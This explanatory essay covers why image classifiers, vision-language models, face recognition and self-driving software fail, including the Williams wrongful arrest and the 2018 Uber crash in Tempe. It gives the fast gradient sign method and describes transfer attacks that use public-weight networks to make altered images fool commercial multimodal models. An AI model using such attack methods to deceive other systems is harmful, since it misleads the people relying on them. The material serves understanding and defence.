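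Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of vehicles and 10 of other objects such as traffic lights and park benches. They first used a program to generate pictures of each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints. The network classified 83% of these pictures correctly, so their artificial look cannot explain its much lower accuracy in the next test. In that test, the program turned each object by random angles about all three axes, moved it to a random place in the camera's view, and generated pictures in bright, medium and dim light. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of these pictures correctly.

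The network misclassified 97% of poses, but this is not an estimate of how often it would fail on a street. Some of the random poses are rare there, such as a bus hanging upside down, and others put the object so far away or so close that a person might struggle too. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Their test of small changes is more worrying. They started from poses that the network had recognised and changed one angle or position at a time. Tilting the object by as little as 8 degrees could produce an error.

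Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified almost all the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong. This suggests that the training photographs were partly responsible, since people usually photograph a bus upright and from the roadside. Adding the missing views to the training data helped mainly with the objects shown in them. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained one network on failing poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it was still 89.2%.

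### How many tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to make one, the fast gradient sign method:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of pixel values, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. ∇ₓJ is the slope of the loss for each pixel, or how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Training uses such slopes to adjust the weights and lower the loss, whereas the attack leaves the weights alone and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

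A linear classifier shows why tiny steps are enough. Suppose a program multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "bus" if the total is above zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the score for a photograph of a cat be −3, which the logistic function converts to a 5% probability of a bus. The attacker may change each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, every change pushes the score up:

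change in score = ε × m × n = 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers the image contains. The score rises from −3 to 2.9, and the probability of a bus from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary camera noise does no such damage.

| Numbers in the image | Change in score, all steps aligned | Typical change, random steps |
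|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Because the images were small, the researchers had to use a larger ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from white to black. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet.

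The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. It cut the digit network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's wrong predictions still had high confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Later measurements don't fully support this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above shows that many small changes can be enough to change the network's answer, but it doesn't explain everything that happens inside a deep network.

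### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel, but an altered object in the street has to fool the classifier at different distances, from different angles and in different light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern designed to work under these conditions. The target network misclassified the sign in the way they intended in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that the network took it for a speed limit sign.

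That network was a classifier, which labels a picture of a sign, but a car also needs a detector to find signs in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the sticker experiment, reported that such signs did not fool standard detectors at the time. The experiment therefore showed that attacks can work on physical objects, but not that a few stickers would have made a car drive through a junction without stopping.

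### Elephant skin and fresh photographs

Image classifiers can fail without any attacker when they rely on different clues from the ones people use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People judge such images by shape. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified the image as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence and ranked a lemur and a black swan next. Networks could use texture as a shortcut on ImageNet, much as they can use a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

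Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet repainted in various artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The network learned to use shape instead and became more accurate and robust. This worked better than adding poses did for Alcorn and colleagues, probably because repainting made texture useless for identifying any object, while the added poses only filled in views of a few. It also shows that the preference for texture came from the training data, not the network itself.

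Commercial products also failed on unfamiliar views. In August 2019 Marcus and Davis retested Amazon's Rekognition on two parts of a picture of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. It now recognised a chair in one with 99.9% confidence, an improvement on their earlier test, but labelled the other as food and confectionery with 86.1% confidence.

Classifiers scored lower even on ordinary photographs if the photographs were new. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Years of tuning against the old test set probably did not cause the drop, because the most heavily tuned networks would then have lost their lead, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The researchers think the new images were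 slightly harder. A buyer could therefore have used the old benchmark to pick the better of two networks, but not to predict how often it would be right.

### What larger and more varied data changed

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images from the web with their captions instead of sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories. Its training data included drawings, paintings and amateur snapshots as well as pictures like those in ImageNet. *TRACER* (2026) reports tests of a mid-sized CLIP network before and after further training on ImageNet by several methods. The last column below gives the results for one of these methods, FLYP.

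| Test set | Contents | CLIP as released | After further training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | original test photographs | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, same procedure | 61.9% | 72.8% |
| ObjectNet | household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 54.2% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 77.7% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that older networks found hard | 50.0% | 48.5% |

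The rows are not directly comparable because some sets use only part of the 1,000 categories. ImageNet-A, for example, covers 200 (*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, 2026). On ImageNetV2, which does allow a comparison, CLIP as released lost 6.4 points, about half as much as the older classifiers. The two columns also show that a large gain on ImageNet can bring little or no gain elsewhere. Further training on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there by 14 points, but raised it by less than one point on ObjectNet and lowered it by more than six on paintings and cartoons. Evidently, CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shift owed a lot to its varied training data, and further training on narrower data reduced that robustness.

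Later systems, called vision-language models, join an image network to a large language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Some have largely solved the problem of recognising objects in unusual positions, such as an overturned bus. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested seven vision-language models on rotated objects. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 96.6% and 97.7% of them, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited time and 70.1% for the best network without a language component. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 84.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%, although both did well when the objects were upright.

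These models recognise a rotated chair more easily than they reason about rotation. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested people and Gemini on comparing geometric figures at various angles. The angle had little effect on people's performance. Gemini did nearly as well as people when the figures were turned by 90 degrees, worse at other angles, and very poorly when each example had a random orientation.

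### Deliberate attacks on current models

The companies that sell the leading models keep the weights secret, so an attacker cannot compute the gradients that the fast gradient sign method needs. Attackers instead use networks whose weights are public. They alter an image until those networks misclassify it, then send it to the commercial model, hoping that it will be misclassified there too.

An image altered to fool one network often fools others. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a photograph of a panda that was altered so that a network would process it as a dog. The ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described it as a dog, and they described an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a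 larger test, with 1,000 pairs of images for each model. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. Testers score how closely the model's description matches the attacker's target picture, and count the attack as a success if the score passes a threshold. With a strict threshold of 0.9 out of 1, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates of only about 3% to 15% for its own attack on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. Many attacks evidently move the description partway towards the target without fully replacing the original subject.

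It is hard to say whether newer models resist adversarial images better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. But the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded more often against Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than against Claude 4.6 (69.2%). Attack methods improve along with the models, so a rising success rate can reflect either a better attack or a weaker model. Such images are made deliberately, so the risk arises where someone gains from deceiving the system, as with the hostile text that attackers plant for AI agents to read.

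### Animals with an extra leg

Models can also fail on images where nobody has tampered with individual pixels and a person can see at once what is odd, such as a picture of a five-legged dog. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add one leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked the images by hand and asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models had counted perfectly on a set of unaltered pictures, but they were right only 2.12% of the time on the altered animals.

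The models also failed on logos with an extra stripe, flags with a missing star and chessboards with an extra row. Their average accuracy across all seven kinds of image was 17%, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. People also made mistakes, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time limits. Removing the background raised the models' accuracy to 38%, which suggests that recognising the familiar subject contributed to the errors.

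Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a cleaner test of newer models, using 554 pairs of images that differed in a single respect, such as a rabbit with two ears or four. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting would be easy. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the normal number in 77% of their errors on altered images. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

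The rise from 2% to nearly 50% in a year doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different images and many of the later alterations were more conspicuous than one extra leg. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning before answering, which may make the models look worse than they are in everyday use. In the four open models where they checked this, switching reasoning on raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Warning all the models that some images were digitally altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

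Models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models still gave the normal number about two thirds of the time. The opposite tendency would be better for inspections meant to find missing parts, such as bolts.

### A missing concept, or features that people cannot see

Alcorn and colleagues thought that their network had a naive understanding of what a fire truck is, and that it classified images well without truly recognising objects. Marcus and Davis would say that it lacked the concept. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that images contain faint patterns that predict the category, although people cannot perceive them and a small change to the image can reverse them. A network trained only to be accurate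 will use these patterns, because its loss function does not favour the ones that people use.

In one experiment, researchers chose a random false label for each photograph in a training set, then altered the photograph slightly so that a network would assign it that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images did well on ordinary, unaltered photographs, even though every training label looked wrong to a person. It can only have learned from the faint patterns introduced by the alterations, so these must carry real information about cats and dogs. This also explains why an image designed to fool one network fools others, because networks trained on similar data pick up the same patterns.

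Three later papers limit this explanation without overturning it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the fragile patterns are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which makes them less strange than they sound. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile patterns are as useful as natural features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples are simply bugs, which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a feature of the data.

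Ilyas and colleagues' account explains the pixel attacks better than the idea of missing concepts does, but it explains less about the failures involving poses and legs. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that networks would need built-in information about three dimensions to cope with turned objects, but the near-human scores of the Gemini models suggest that varied data could replace much of that information. This counts against the strong claim that the shortcomings are inherent to deep learning.

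The models' errors on dogs with extra legs are better evidence for the critics, although the fault seems to lie in how the models use visual information. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The models therefore had the information but still answered as if dogs always have four legs. Someone with a working concept of a dog knows that dogs normally have four legs and that a particular dog may not.

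Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested whether models can set such expectations aside. They put 16 solved examples before each question, balanced between normal and altered images. Without any change to its weights, the largest model in their main series improved by 27 points on altered images and by about 3 on normal ones. The smaller models in the series gained much less. Vo and colleagues had tried examples of altered animals without success, so the result may depend on the model and on the mix of examples. In the counting task, the largest model's accuracy on normal animals fell by 6 points, so a user who doesn't know which pictures are unusual gets some new mistakes on ordinary ones along with the improvement.

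## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to identify an unknown person in a photograph. The software compares the photograph with a database of mugshots or driving licence pictures and returns the closest matches. In official tests on good photographs, leading programs now find the right person almost every time. But American police have arrested several innocent people after a search returned the wrong face.

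### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief took watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Investigators had two blurry images from the shop's surveillance video, according to Metro Times. White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024) that a facial recognition search returned the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from nearby Farmington Hills.

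*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, a New York Times article (Hill, 2020), reports that police then put the licence photo in a lineup of six pictures and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked Williams. She had seen the thief only in the video. The software match and her identification both came from the same blurry footage, although they appeared to give the police two pieces of evidence.

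Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on his behalf. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that Detroit had no policy on face recognition and did not train officers in its dangers.

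The city settled in June 2024 and paid $300,000. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* and ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* set out most of the terms:

- Police may not request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup.
- They may not hold a lineup based solely on such a lead. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
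- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of errors on people of colour.
- The department reviews cases from 2017 to 2023 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.
- The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Williams's arrest was the first of its kind to become public. In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre, put the number of known wrongful arrests in the United States at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which drew on a Fox News report. The ACLU had counted at least 15 by June, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Compilers use different criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical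 Fixes* gives only nine documented cases as of March 2026.

All these figures are minimums, because a defendant may never learn that police ran a search. Calculating an error rate from them would require knowing how many searches American police carry out.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A face matcher first finds the face in the picture and crops it to a standard position. A neural network then converts it into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The finished network can therefore compare photographs of people who were not in its training data.

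A common way to compare two vectors is to scale each to length 1, multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose each vector has only three numbers and the unknown person's is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A database photo with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.96, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48. With a threshold of 0.9, the program returns only the first. Scores tend to drop when a picture is dark or badly angled, so a lower threshold would help the program find the right person in such pictures, but the program would also return more photos of other people.

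Police can also search without a threshold and receive the most similar faces, however low their scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, calls this setting "investigation" in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, describes this weakness in his lawsuit against the police (WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026)).

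Police arrested Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant 300 miles from his home. The software had reported a 93% match. That figure is only a measure of how similar the software rates the two pictures. It can easily be mistaken for a 93% chance that they show the same person, but that chance also depends on how many other people were in the database and whether the culprit was among them.

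### Ten million comparisons

A false match rate that sounds negligible can produce many false matches in a large database, or gallery. If f is the chance that the program wrongly matches two different people and N is the number of people in the gallery, then on average:

false matches per search = f × N

If the false match rate is one in a million per comparison and the gallery holds ten million photos, a search returns about ten false matches, whether or not the right person is in it. If that person is in the gallery and the program finds them, they are one of about eleven candidates.

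| People in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 40 million | 40 | practically certain |

The last column assumes that comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true because relatives and people of similar age and ancestry resemble one another. Reducing the chance of a false match to about 1% in a gallery of ten million would require a false match rate of one in a billion per comparison. That requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses.

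A British test reported by Computer Weekly shows the same effect. Software from the Japanese company NEC falsely matched one person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Investigators often search far larger collections. The Florida system that produced Dillon's name holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

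### Unequal errors

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a face as male or female. These programs do not compare the face with a gallery or identify the person. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and grouped them by gender and skin tone. Overall accuracy was between about 88% and 94%. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

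In two standard collections of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a system could score well overall while doing badly on darker-skinned people. The companies improved their systems quickly once the results were public. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found error rates for darker-skinned women of about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM.

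NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019) did cover identification. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photos show the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When algorithms searched a gallery of photos for a match, as police do, African American women had the highest false match rates. Missed matches varied much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three.

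Training data probably explains a good part of this. A network learns from the faces in its training data how to tell people apart. If those include few Black women, it may give different Black women similar vectors, and a single threshold for everyone will then let through more false matches among them. NIST's finding that several algorithms developed in China did not have the usual excess of false matches on East Asian faces supports this explanation, though NIST did not train networks to test it.

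The differences also depended on the product. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, stresses that six suppliers had identification algorithms with undetectable differences in false matches, and that some of the six supplied the FBI. This is good evidence that unequal error rates are not inherent in face recognition, but it doesn't show that error rates are equal at agencies that use other algorithms.

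In NIST's ongoing face recognition tests, the leading algorithms now miss fewer than one in a hundred people when they search a gallery of millions of photos for a match to a good mugshot.

### A test of the British police system

All UK police forces can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the database's face-search program, made by the German company Cognitec, for its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The gallery included a photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in another 3,914.

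With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table below shows the results with a threshold. Its last three columns give the share of searches that returned a false match when the right person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | All searches | Searches for Black women | Searches for white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
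| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Police could therefore have removed almost all of the inequality by choosing a higher threshold, though they would have missed a few more suspects. They raised the threshold in November 2024, after the laboratory reported the bias, but lowered it again the same month. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The police lead for the database told DESIblitz that the decision to lower it was made "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's figures,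 the system achieves this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false match rates are very unequal.

A false match harms the innocent person in the gallery, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the photograph. Who is searched for therefore also affects who gets flagged. When the laboratory used a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the top false candidates were Black women. When it weighted the searches to match police arrest figures, the share fell to 9%, which was still far above Black women's share of those arrests, about 1%.

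The Home Office has since bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests on the replacement says that, at suitable settings, the program can be highly accurate with no significant difference between groups.

### When police treat a lead as proof

Vendors and police defend the technology by saying that it is very accurate and that a match is only a lead that officers must check. It can also save time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications that used to take around fourteen days typically took minutes. However, Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police inspectors in November 2026 called the tool valuable but found that forces could not clearly show that it had improved their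 performance.

The claim of high accuracy is well supported for good photographs but much less certain for the images police often have. The laboratory's test contained no surveillance stills, and its photos were in focus with about 200 pixels between the eyes. In Dillon's case, an officer photographed a screen playing the security footage. According to the lawsuit, the picture was low in resolution, with the face partly in shadow and turned to one side (Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026)). British auditors also found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

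Some face recognition programs, including the one British police use, have unequal error rates, as critics say. It is harder to show that those errors led to particular arrests. Nine of the first ten publicised wrongful arrests in the United States involved Black people, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. That fits the unequal error rates, but it could also reflect whom police search for and whose photos they hold. The British inspectors could not establish with certainty whether bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

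The promise that officers will check a match has the least support. One problem is that the usual checks are not independent of the search. A program that picks the most similar face out of millions will return someone who looks like the culprit, whether or not that person is guilty. A witness who sees that face in a lineup is likely to choose it, especially because police select the other photos to resemble the program's candidate rather than the culprit. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, attribute at least seven of the American arrests to lineups of this kind. The same problem affects an officer who compares the two pictures by eye.

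Records of a person's whereabouts are better evidence than a face match or a photo lineup because they do not depend on appearance. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested Jalil Richardson over the sale of a stolen car after an 85% face recognition match, although he lived 400 miles away and his time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent 86 days in custody. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, but Reason magazine could identify only one other investigative step, a photo lineup.

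Police can avoid wrongful arrests by requiring other evidence before acting on a face recognition match. In 2025 two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota had the same match linking a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, to a series of bank thefts. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while Fargo police obtained a warrant. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges.

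A written rule is not enough to stop police from trusting face recognition matches too much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that British guidance has long classed a match as intelligence, not evidence, but inspectors found that some investigators did not know this. A police department in Florence, Kentucky, also treated matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police wrongly arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case against a detective proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

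This safeguard would be necessary even if face matching were perfect. In another Jacksonville case, a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photos that he had copied from a stranger's Facebook page. Police searched for the face and arrested the stranger, a supermarket assistant manager. The search had correctly identified the man in the photos, but he had not sent them.

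## Self-driving cars: the Uber crash in Tempe and Waymo's record

A person supervising a self-driving car may have two or three seconds to notice a mistake. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone. Waymo has since put thousands of driverless cars on American streets, and they injure people much less often than human drivers do. But they have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed roadworks, and continued to do so after Waymo issued fixes.

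### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own records. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with eight radars, ten cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. The times and labels below come from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

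| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software classified the woman as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | nowhere (standing still) |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | vehicle and unknown object by turns | nowhere, or along the left lane |
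| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 110 metres from the woman when the radar first detected her. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) stops in about 29 metres. The car was still about 48 metres from her 2.5 seconds before impact. The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop, so the failure was in how the software responded.

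The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. A woman walking beside a bicycle does not clearly belong to any of the classes, and each time her class changed, the software stopped using the positions that showed she was moving sideways. Two positions a second apart would have shown that something was approaching the car's lane at walking pace, whatever its class.

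Correctly labeling the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people who cross elsewhere. The software could estimate a pedestrian's path from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the victim as one. Even if it had worked exactly as Uber intended, it would still have struggled with people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is common on American streets, so much of the fault was in the specification.

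### Why the car did not brake

The software began what Uber called action suppression 1.2 seconds before impact, when the woman was in the car's lane and the car could no longer steer around her. For one second, it held back the planned braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking or swerving violently when the software detected a hazard that did not exist, as it sometimes did. Hospitals face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases when they set the threshold of a sepsis alarm, but in Tempe a missed hazard could kill someone within a second.

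After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and plan a gradual slowdown, even if braking harder could make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation shows what this cost. With 22 metres left and a speed of 19.2 metres per second (43 mph), immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have given an impact speed of

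v = √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

or about 17 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. If the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to respond, the impact speed would have been about 27 mph. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive at either of these speeds. The calculation leaves out a second limit, on how abruptly the braking could build up. Under that limit the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than it had.

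Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize between commands from two systems.

After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing priority rules with Volvo. It also ended action suppression, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. When Uber ran the crash data through the new software, it identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more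 than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had studied for months, so it shows that they could correct these faults but not how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

### Automation complacency

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

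It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automatic system to stop watching it closely. This over-trust grows as the system improves. A supervisor who looks away for five seconds nearly always looks back to find that nothing has happened, which makes looking away again seem safer. The operator in Tempe was on her second lap of the same route. When the system had last alerted her, more than 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control within three seconds. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but this one came 0.2 seconds before impact. Until then, preventing the crash depended on her noticing the danger unprompted, the task that complacency impairs most.

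Uber had made the operator's inattention more likely by removing the second operator from its test cars after a tablet simplified the monitoring task, and by rarely reviewing recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining operator. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood and crossed outside a crosswalk.

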